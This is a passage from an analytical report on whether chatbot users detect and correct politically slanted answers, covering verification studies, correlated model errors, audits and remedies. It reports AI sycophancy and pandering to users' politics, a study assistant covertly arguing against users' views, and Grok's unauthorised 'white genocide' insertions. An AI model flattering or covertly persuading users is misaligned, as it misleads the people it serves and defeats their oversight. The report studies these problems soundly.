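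People also misremember what they do, or describe what they think they should do, as the Reuters Institute warns about its own figures. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 115 of the 199 people wrote that they checked some answers and not others, depending on the answer, but only 54 showed that pattern in their visits to ordinary websites. Some of the others may have checked with another AI tool or relied on a feeling that something was off, which the count of websites would miss. But people probably think their checking is more selective than it is.

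Click rates in logs also miss checks that people make elsewhere. The share of replies that question an answer probably overstates how often people question answers, because it leaves out everyone who didn't reply.

### What prompts people to check

*Where Information Comes From*, by CNTI, a research organisation that studies news and technology, draws on interviews with weekly chatbot users in the United States and India. It found that people checked an answer mainly when it contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, someone asking about legal rights might consult a government website. People usually didn't check answers that felt right.

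These triggers correspond to p and V in the checking rule. They also help explain why errors didn't prompt checking in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Participants rated their familiarity with the subjects at about 2 out of 7, so they had few beliefs for a wrong answer to contradict, and the stakes were 10 pence. Users who get a slanted answer about an unfamiliar policy would often also have few beliefs for it to contradict and little at stake.

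Easy access could discourage checking. Many of CNTI's interviewees took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". CNTI doesn't estimate how common this attitude is, but it would help explain why people are satisfied with references they never open.

Conversation logs support the idea that disagreement prompts people to react. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined about 1,800 ChatGPT conversations in which the user had stated an opinion. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant clearly challenged their opinion, compared with 8.2% after the assistant endorsed it.

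Whether the assistant was right seemed to matter less than whether it agreed with the user. After a challenge, users pushed back 24% of the time if an AI judge rated the assistant wrong and 19% if it rated the assistant right. After an endorsement, the figures were 12% and 7%. This analysis was exploratory. When a different AI model judged a smaller set of challenges, the gap was larger, at 27% against 14%, so users may notice more errors than the main figures suggest. But when the assistant wrongly agreed with them, users did not push back about 88% of the time. They would therefore rarely push back against an assistant that slants its answers towards their own politics.

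Users can at least see a refusal, and some dispute it. Biswas and Lin found that, in conversations that began with a request for information, refusals were more closely associated with users disputing the response than with their asking for evidence.

When people check an answer, they may not look for slant. *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) observed 30 adults in the summer of 2023 as they used Google and Microsoft's Bing Chat to research questions about science. With the chatbot, participants often checked whether it had summarised its sources accurately, not whether other sources agreed. Others relied on recognising a website's name. Comparing a summary with its source can expose a misquotation, but it won't show that the chatbot chose sources from only one side.

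The participants all talked with the chatbot and could have asked why it had picked those sources, but the team's own summary, *Who says that’s true?*, reports that almost nobody did. Even professional training may not be enough to make people use the checking tools available to them. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI for their own work. Only a few of them used Google's Gemini, which has a built-in function for double-checking its answers, and none of those few used that function.

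## When users do check, are they corrected?

In the search-button experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened more ordinary websites were no more likely to answer correctly. People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, did somewhat better. A one-standard-deviation increase in visits to these sources was associated with about 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

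Yazan and colleagues' more detailed results cast doubt on their suggestion that a second AI tool may be a good way to check. The advantage of using one came mainly from questions the chatbot had answered correctly. When the chatbot was wrong, neither AI sources nor websites made a statistically significant difference. A second AI seems to have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them correct wrong ones, though the estimate for wrong answers is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

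People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used more than usual. If the extra sources had been correcting mistakes, accuracy should have risen on those questions. Perhaps people who usually use several AI tools are just better at this kind of task.

All these figures are correlations, because people chose their own sources. Someone who finds a question confusing may open five websites and still get it wrong, which makes websites look unhelpful. The questions also put websites at a disadvantage, since the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. For example, the chatbot sometimes named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but a participant who checked Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries would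 have found Venezuela ranked above Colombia.

### Searching can make false news more believable

To measure the effect of searching, researchers have to decide at random who searches. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge popular news articles and encouraged or required some participants to search online first. The table shows the results for articles that professional fact-checkers rated false or misleading.

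| Experiment | When people judged the article | Compared with | Rise in the share who called it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | People not told to search | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | Their own rating before searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Three to six months later | Their own rating before searching | 6.6 points |
| 4 (COVID-19 only) | Within 72 hours | Their own rating before searching | 6.7 points |
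| 5 | Within 72 hours | People not told to search | 10.7 points |

In the first experiment, the share rose from about 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. Some people in experiments 2 to 4 may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked them twice. Experiments 1 and 5 avoid this problem by comparing separate, randomly chosen groups.

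Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. It seems to make people more willing to believe whatever they check, especially when the source is obscure. Most of the news people read is true, so a habit of searching could still leave them better informed overall, though it is much less useful against false articles.

The effect of searching seems to depend on the quality of the results. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to a news site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as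 much as people who hadn't searched.

Aslett and colleagues explain this with data voids, subjects on which a search engine finds little credible material. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. About 9% of all searches used the article's exact headline or web address, and people with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. Because the searchers differed, the comparison can't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs.

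An assistant's answer also gives users words to search with. Someone who reads that China's government wants to "create a clean space" online and then searches for that phrase may well find official sources that use it.

Later studies have more mixed results. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalysed Aslett and colleagues' data and found that successful searches tended to involve several queries and better search results. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the web. But they already doubted the videos before searching, and the study compared the same people before and after, so some of the change could come from having more time to think.

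AI search may do less harm than ordinary search in data voids, where reliable coverage is scarce. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford describes a follow-up study from the same New York University lab that compared Google with Perplexity, an AI search tool. In data voids, Perplexity also raised belief in false news, but much less than Google did. Many Perplexity users double-checked with Google, which makes the comparison less clear.

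That result fits NPR's test of foreign propaganda, in which chatbots challenged false stories more often than search results did. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots with web access are a "good way for users to start to investigate these issues".

AI summaries on search pages are a weaker check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's summaries for 3,611 health questions and estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Unsupported statements can still be true, but someone who uses Google to check a chatbot will often read one of these summaries first, and the cited pages may not support it.

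### Searching for what one already believes

People can also slant a search by how they phrase it. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, people rated their beliefs about six subjects, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term for each. Those with a more favourable view tended to write more favourable terms, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. Most terms were neutral, and the share that were slanted ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus.

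The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they wondered about. Only 8% of them said they had tried to confirm what they already believed. People can therefore narrow a search without meaning to.

The wording of a search affects what people believe afterwards. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for phrases such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six subjects, people's beliefs then differed in the direction of the phrase, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. When the researchers secretly showed everyone the same balanced results, the assigned phrase made no difference, so the search results had caused the earlier differences.

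The effect also appeared with AI. In one study, 774 people each saw an answer that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had given to one of two opposing phrases. Beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation between the two groups, even though ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the other side. Microsoft's AI version of Bing sometimes broadened a query on its own, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but the effect persisted for caffeine.

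But narrow phrasing explains only a small part of why beliefs survive a search. In a study of 751 people, the link between beliefs before and after searching was 0.64 when people used their own search terms and 0.55 when everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". The direction of people's own terms accounted for only about 7% of the link. Most people kept roughly their original view whichever way they searched.

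Talking to an AI does not always entrench what people already think. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with an AI brought people's decisions closer together, though most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected otherwise. This is good if the AI gives sound advice, but people may be converging on a slant if the advice is slanted.

### When a second assistant has the same slant

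A second assistant can correct the first only if it doesn't make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a hiring task. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

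Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong answers, or from errors in the answer key where the models are right. The questions also test knowledge rather than political balance. Still, the result suggests that a second leading assistant is a less independent check than users might expect from a different brand.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose two assistants each give slanted answers to 30% of questions on a subject, always in the same direction. Let *q* be that 30%, and let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 0 if their slants are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. When the first answer is slanted, the chance that the second is slanted too is

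**q + ρ(1 − q)**

| Correlation (ρ) | Both answers slanted | Second answer fair when the first is slanted | Chance of slant when the two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 49% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 28% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

With unrelated slants, a second assistant exposes most slanted answers. At a correlation of 0.6, it exposes barely a quarter of them. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. A user who finds that the two assistants agree can lower the chance of slant from 30% to 16% in the first case, but only to 26% in the second. Someone who doesn't know about the correlation will feel more reassured than they should. (Kim and colleagues' 60% isn't a value of ρ, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.)

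Slants can become correlated when models are trained on the same text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* study that Osmonbekov reported, searched an open collection of training text for news that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with such news, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that filtered out official sites would miss most of them.

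Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to American models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When an AI model judged the pairs instead, the figure was 68.8% for answers from Claude Sonnet, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A Chinese speaker who checked GPT-4o against Claude would therefore often get the same tilt from both, even though competing companies make them.

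The comparison shows that answers differ by language, but it doesn't show which answer is fairer. Companies keep their training data secret, and Chinese-language writing might be friendlier to China for reasons other than state control. But a wider test supports the researchers' explanation. It covered 37 countries, and in those with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. People who read two languages may get a better check by asking again in the other language than by asking a rival assistant in the same one.

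The choice of second assistant still matters. Osmonbekov reports that in the Oversight Board's tests, a user who switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Llama 4 Maverick for a flyer about Xi Jinping would have met the same refusals. Gemini 3 Pro refused three times out of five, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

People don't seem to account for the possibility that several AIs share the same error. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants advised by a panel of AIs tended to conform when the panel was unanimous. A single dissenting AI weakened the pressure to conform but did not reliably make participants more accurate, and they still had to work out which AI was right.

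If an assistant's slant is stable, asking it again is close to the case in the bottom row of the table. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people did the same tasks with ChatGPT in two stages. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, with no meaningful change in accuracy. Some said they had become more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer.

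### Checks that work better

Media-literacy teachers recommend lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check its claims and publisher against independent sources. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes a version called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. This differs from pasting a headline into Google, which tends to return more copies of the same story. Looking up the publisher or searching for the subject in neutral words may return other information.

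Lateral reading, which means checking a source by consulting other sources, is harder with an assistant because, as Biswas and Lin point out, the same system may make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the evidence. A user who asks the assistant whether its sources are reliable is still consulting the same source.

Some experimental evidence supports doing one's own search. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people judged an AI's answers using web results. Those who ran their own searches became better at recognising true answers, while those who saw only the results the AI supplied did not. The experiment concerned factual accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people would also find a missing side of an argument.

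More searching isn't enough if people search in the same way. When Leung and Urminsky asked some participants to run a second search about caffeine, their final beliefs were tied to their original ones at least as closely as after one search. The study had only 130 participants, so it could have missed a small benefit. Asking people beforehand how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs worked better. It roughly halved the gap between those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits and those assigned to search for its risks.

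The best test of a broader answer was a preregistered trial with ChatGPT. In it, 793 people each wrote a question about how age affects mental abilities, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions of the chatbot. One version was told to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other was told to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both answered the person's own question in about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98 on the study's scale, compared with 3.40). The two groups rated their answers equally useful and relevant.

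The trial shows that one broad answer can change what people believe without annoying them. It doesn't show that their beliefs became more accurate, because the researchers had no correct score to compare them with. A balanced answer could also mislead people on a subject where the evidence is one-sided. Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects on politically polarised subjects, where people may dismiss whatever they dislike.

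The researchers had told the chatbot to include the other side, so nobody in the trial had to look for it. Any user can give an assistant the same instruction.

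## Can end users hold AI providers to account for slant?

A user who tells an assistant to cover both sides may get a better answer, but everyone else still gets the default one. Only the provider can change the default, and users can pressure the provider by leaving or complaining. Both are forms of end-user oversight, which relies on ordinary users to detect, report or punish bad behaviour by an AI system.

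### Would users leave?

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Four in five had tried more than one, but 84% relied mainly on either ChatGPT or Gemini.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% |
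| Claude | 34% | 7% |
| Grok | 20% | 2% |

People seem to switch assistants when they can judge quality for themselves. Claude is the main assistant of only 7% of users, but 33% of those who use AI for coding mainly use Claude for it, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Code is much easier to test than a political answer, though programmers may also choose Claude because their colleagues do.

Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price, privacy and whether answers contained sponsored content. Political slant wasn't included, and the closest feature was sponsored content, which people would pay about $6.46 a month to avoid, compared with $11.20 to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. But participants were told which plans had sponsored answers, while no assistant is labeled with how far left it leans.

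The survey's results on privacy suggest how much that label might matter. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on them. The survey covered five protective tools, such as deleting chat history, and those who knew used on average about a third of a tool more than those who didn't. An extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with half that difference. If slant works the same way, general worry about biased AI won't lead many people to leave a particular assistant.

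Velez and colleagues provide some evidence on whether users would leave a slanted assistant. After eight weeks with an assistant that covertly argued against their view of basic income, people rated it 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than people with an unmodified assistant rated theirs, and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. The two groups sent about the same number of messages, but the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, so message counts don't show whether people would have stayed without payment. People would probably be even slower to leave an assistant that slanted its answers toward their own views.

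Anyone who does leave has to find an assistant with less slant, and an assistant's brand is not a reliable sign of how it will answer. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Arya, the chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question in two political quizzes. Yet The Decoder reports that Arya leaned left more often than not in the *Post*'s test. Chatbots had to choose from fixed options in the quizzes, which may explain the difference. In the Brookings tests, the only outlets Truth Social's chatbot cited were a handful of conservative-leaning ones, but its quiz answers were still liberal.

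### Using two assistants without comparing them

About 43% of the people in Zou's survey used different assistants for different kinds of task, but Zou didn't ask whether they ever put the same question to two of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), based on a much smaller survey, found that 170 users had an average of 2.83 assistants each and that only 17.6% used just one. It infers that switching is easy. That may be right, but someone who uses Claude for code and ChatGPT for everything else still reads only ChatGPT's account of a protest.

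In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited ten people in their twenties who regularly combined several AI assistants and asked them to keep a diary of their AI use for four days. All ten had a main assistant and used the others for particular jobs. One participant brainstormed an essay with ChatGPT and then had Claude polish it.

Four of the ten also cross-checked answers. One of them would paste Claude's answer into ChatGPT and ask for its response, hoping to start a debate between the two. They were trying to catch unreliable or invented claims, and none of the examples is about politics. Some people evidently do compare assistants, but most of this group didn't mention it, even though they were unusually keen users.

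The diaries also show why a dissatisfied user might stay with an assistant. Four people sometimes kept to a familiar one because a new one wouldn't have information about their background. A wildlife photographer said that Gemini knew he was crazy about birds and that retraining Claude would take a whole day. Three people tended to blame their own prompts for a poor answer, so they rewrote the question. That is often sensible, but it means the provider doesn't learn that the answer was poor.

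### Do users look for a slant they like?

Some users might choose a slanted assistant on purpose. Psychologists call a preference for sources that agree with one's beliefs selective exposure, and *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three online studies of it with ChatGPT.

In the first study, about 1,000 people wrote political prompts. It found only limited evidence that they asked for agreement, and none that they avoided opposing views. The second study tested how 970 people reacted to an answer. Answers that contradicted their views seemed least credible to them, and reading one made them more likely to seek information that agreed with them. In the third, 495 people chose which arguments to read from ChatGPT's previews, and they picked more that supported their views than opposed them.

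People mostly asked fair questions but judged the answers by whether they agreed with them. This is a problem for end-user oversight, because a provider that removed a slant could lose credibility with the users who shared it, and those users might be the ones who complained.

An assistant may also agree with users without being asked to. For *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had an AI model play five American political characters, from far left to far right, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The characters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their politics. According to the paper, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

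That range probably overstates what happens to ordinary users. The researchers told the characters to win the chatbot over, and each character decided for itself when it had succeeded. Someone who asks a single neutral question gives a chatbot much less to agree with. The ChatGPT model tested, GPT-4o, is also old by now.

The chatbots' agreement with users also had limits. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election, ChatGPT gave the far-right character a flat no about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with over 85% for the centrist and the two left-wing characters. But it rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good almost every time, whoever was asking. The chatbots seem to have adjusted their answers mainly when they could hedge without saying something plainly false.

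The news sources the assistants recommended are a more direct problem for users who seek correction. Grok gave 60% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the far-left character and 52% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the far-right character. If the characters' politics had made no difference, each of the five would have received about a fifth of each kind. A user who asks an assistant where to check its answer could therefore end up at an outlet with the same slant.

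Bisbee and colleagues also looked at 7,674 real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT tended to repeat the term the user wrote, whether "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker". This is only a correlation, but it suggests the effect isn't just a product of the staged arguments.

Newer models differ a lot in how much they adapt their answers to a user's views. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports 7,500 scripted conversations on five topics. In the abortion conversations, users revealed their views in small talk before asking whether abortion should be legal. GPT-5.5's answers moved by about 3 points on a 0-to-10 scale between strongly conservative and strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals, and Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. All six models went along with users' opinions of pineapple on pizza, so restraint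 on abortion seems to be the developers' choice rather than an inability to adapt.

Some contrary evidence comes from a *Financial Times* analysis, described by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, in which chatbots drew hardline partisans on both sides away from the extremes, even when the chatbots had information about the users' politics. The findings can both be true, because an assistant can shift towards a far-left user and still be well to that user's right.

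### Why approval ratings can reward slant

Providers learn what people like partly from ratings. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and paid raters rank alternative answers during training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* explains that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their rankings learn to agree.

Suppose 80% of users approve of an answer that leans their way, 65% of a balanced one, and 40% of one that leans the other way. A provider testing three versions of its assistant on equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users would see these hypothetical results.

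| Version | Approval among left-wing users | Approval among right-wing users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leans left | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Gives both sides | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Leans towards each user | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Ratings do some good, because the balanced version gets higher ratings than the one that always leans left. But the tailored version gets higher ratings than both. If the provider follows the ratings, it will replace a slant that half its users dislike with slants that hardly anyone complains about.

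Real users may value balance more than this. Andrew Hall reports in freesystems that, in his study with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best, followed by answers that leaned their own way. Hall suspects that this considered judgement may differ from what people enjoy during a conversation. If so, a provider would learn more from asking people to compare two answers than from counting thumbs-ups.

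### Complaints that worked

User complaints have sometimes made a provider withdraw a change within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, and people soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, withdrew the update and explained what had gone wrong. According to freesystems, the company also said it would rely less on short-term feedback and on guesses about what users wanted. Users' own approval may have helped to cause the flattery.

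The following month, Velez and colleagues recount, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and reversed it.

Users didn't need to know anything about South Africa to see that something was wrong when Grok brought it up in a reply about baseball. Many people received the same message, and they could find each other quickly because Grok posts many of its replies publicly on X. GPT-4o's conversations were private, but its flattery turned up on all sorts of subjects. It also appeared suddenly, so regular users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before.

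Slanted answers to political questions usually have none of these features. In the *Post*'s test, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time, according to The Decoder. Each of those answers was on topic, so a single reader would have had little reason to find it odd.

A slant is even harder to spot when it depends on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. A liberal user might have noticed that Grok had become less agreeable, but not that it still accommodated conservatives. The average position stayed about the same, so even an audit that ignored who was asking would have missed the change.

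A provider can respond quickly to a complaint without making its answers fairer. In July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that the next day a new version named low birth rates instead. The complaint succeeded overnight because it came from the company's owner, and a user who preferred the first answer had no similar way to get it back.

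### What end-user oversight needs

Complaints can correct a slant only if users notice it and have somewhere to report it. Someone must then combine the reports, and the provider must be willing to act on them.

Among Americans who get news from chatbots, 24% find it easy to tell what is true, a third find it difficult, and 42% aren't sure, according to Pew Research Center. About half at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. This shows that they are somewhat alert to errors, but they may be wrong about which items are inaccurate, and omissions can slant an answer even if everything in it is accurate.

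Reporting is easy if a thumbs-down counts as a report, but a thumbs-down doesn't distinguish a user who has found a serious omission from one who dislikes a true answer.

Pooling complaints from many users can make up for some of that confusion. Suppose 1% of users complain about a fair answer because they disagree with it, and 2% complain about a slanted one. If the assistant gave 100,000 answers on a subject, the provider would get about 1,000 complaints if the answers were fair and about 2,000 if they were slanted. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than about 100, so the provider could easily see that something was wrong, though no individual user could. But if the assistant tailored its slant to each user, complaints might fall to 500, which would look like an improvement to the provider.

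Usually, only the provider has the complete set of conversations. It can study them without staff reading people's chats, as Anthropic did when it used a privacy-preserving method to estimate how many of 250,000 American conversations were about elections. Outsiders depend on public posts and donated logs. Bisbee and colleagues used a donated collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations. After examining several hundred thousand, they had found 39 users who explicitly called themselves liberal and three who explicitly called themselves conservative, too few to tell whether ChatGPT treats the two groups differently.

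The last step depends on the provider's incentives. OpenAI had a good reason to withdraw a model that was embarrassing it in public. A provider has less reason to fix a slant that pleases most users who receive it, or one that its owner wants.

### The case for relying on users

Even so, users can cover more subjects than auditors and notice problems sooner. Every day they ask about a wide range of subjects, including local disputes that an auditor would be unlikely to think of. Auditors need time to design a study, and a provider may have replaced the model by the time they publish. GPT-4o's users reported problems within days of a release that had passed whatever checks OpenAI ran.

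Long-term users also see how the product behaves once it has a history with them, which an auditor with a new account would not. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT changed its answers to fit political views it had inferred from its memory and from users' custom instructions, even on questions unrelated to what the user had said.

Not every user has to take part. A few journalists, researchers and hobbyists could be enough to embarrass a provider over slanted answers, much as careful shoppers are said to keep prices down for careless ones. This works best when the provider fixes the fault for everyone. Relying on users also avoids giving a government the job of deciding what counts as neutral.

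This is a strong case for using complaints to detect sudden, widespread faults, but a much weaker one for using them to detect a stable political slant, because users have no earlier version to compare with and may like the slanted answers.

### Outside audits

Audits are most useful for checks that users can't easily do themselves. An auditor can put the same question to an assistant hundreds of times, change only the user's apparent politics, and repeat the test after each release. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for answers that have become more political since the last test, even without access to the provider's instructions.

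Large audits are also feasible. During the 2024 US presidential race, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). The answers changed to varying degrees when the prompt included a statement such as "I am a Democrat".

But an audit's result depends on how auditors measure slant. In the Brookings tests, on one political quiz Grok had moved to the right since earlier testing, while another quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an audit by the company Forum AI in which 90% of four chatbots' election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three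 faults, so it doesn't show how many answers were slanted.

Auditors may also test a different version of an assistant from the one people use. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok through developer interfaces and ran the other three on the researchers' own computers. Consumer apps add instructions, filters and memory, any of which could change the answers.

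### Providers' own tests

Providers can test a model before anyone uses it, and only they can compare the results with all their real traffic. OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic gives its model pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions and checks whether it treats both even-handedly.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* notes that both tests use a single question and answer. They can catch a model that writes a better essay for one side, or one that follows the slant of a loaded question. They could miss a model that gives a balanced first answer and then drifts towards the user's views over several turns. In that audit, the user's views affected DeepSeek's replies on abortion about three times as strongly after the user had stated them four times as after the user had stated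 them once.

Brookings also criticises the providers' tests as opaque because outsiders can't tell how the companies developed them, whether a company could game them, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic mean the same thing by bias. It recommends a shared standard that outside evaluators can apply. That would make companies' results comparable, but somebody would still have to choose the questions and decide what counts as a fair answer. Publishing the prompts and answers would let people who disagree with those choices rescore the answers, though it would also make it easier to train a model to pass the tests.

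### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Several remedies try to help users directly, but few have faced a test on AI assistants that measured slant or belief.

| Remedy | Tested on AI assistants? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A general warning about bias or manipulation | Yes | Mixed |
| Saying which party an assistant favours | Yes | Less persuasion, even when the assistant was right |
| Showing the instructions behind a slant | Yes | About half as much persuasion |
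| A balanced answer by default | Yes, in a trial about ageing | Different beliefs, with no loss in ratings |
| Side-by-side answers | For convenience, not for slant | Unknown |
| A menu of political perspectives | As a prototype only | Unknown |
| A prompt to compare sources | Not for slant | Unknown |
| Temporary use of another assistant | No | Worked for search engines and censored news |

US federal policy relies partly on disclosure. An executive order is meant to limit government purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the accompanying guidance, as quoted by freesystems, developers should not encode partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Because the order concerns government purchases, it affects consumer assistants only indirectly.

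Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and so promotes conservative values in the name of neutrality. Hall objects to the exception for slant that a user has prompted, because he thinks it encourages assistants to guess what users want. An assistant might look through a user's history, find sympathy for one side, and present that side's best case without saying so. The user would probably find the answer convincing and never learn what it had left out.

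Hall has a point, because telling an assistant about one's politics isn't the same as asking it for a partisan answer. The guidance would protect users better if it required an explicit request for such an answer. The guidance also can't make developers disclose a slant they don't know about.

Hall proposes letting users openly choose a perspective. In his prototype, they first get a neutral answer and can then ask for, say, a libertarian one. He also sketches a version that shows answers from different perspectives side by side, and another where users pick a perspective before they start. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta, admits that people might rarely use the first version and find the other two annoying. He hasn't tested whether the prototype leaves anyone better informed.

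Users shown two models' answers side by side would not need to suspect a slant before looking for one. People readily saw slant when Hall's team asked them to compare answers, but they had been told to look for it. *LLMartini* (2025), which describes a tool for comparing several models, found that users typically looked at the answers' overall structure before comparing details. Users also said that different models gave similar results for questions with fairly fixed answers. Someone who learns this from factual questions may stop comparing before they ask a political one. Users would also still miss a slant that both models share.

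Kulp reports that Sarah Cen, who led the MIT study, suggests that assistants should start with a fairly generic answer and add depth as the conversation continues. The generic start would help people who read only the first reply. Later replies are riskier because assistants have tended to move closer to users' views as users revealed more about themselves. A provider that adopted Cen's idea would need to test later replies as well as the first.

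An assistant could easily prompt users to compare accounts by ending a political answer with the main point on which other accounts differ and a link to one of them. The search-button experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because everyone in it had the button. A controlled test could show the prompt to half of an assistant's users and count how many opened the other account. It would also have to measure what users believed afterwards, because opening another account doesn't necessarily leave them better informed.

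Outside AI, having people try an alternative temporarily has the best record of changing what they use. Four paid quizzes got Beijing students reading a newspaper they had ignored, and when people were paid to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who switched stayed with it. Zou's findings on AI assistants are consistent with this. Among Claude users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Using Claude may have increased trust in it, but people who already trusted it may also have been more likely to try it. Zou suggests an experiment to separate the two explanations.

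Even if trying a second assistant does raise trust in it, people might just accept its default answers instead of the first assistant's. Researchers studying slant would have to pay people to ask both assistants the same political questions for a few weeks, then stop paying them and see who still compared the answers.
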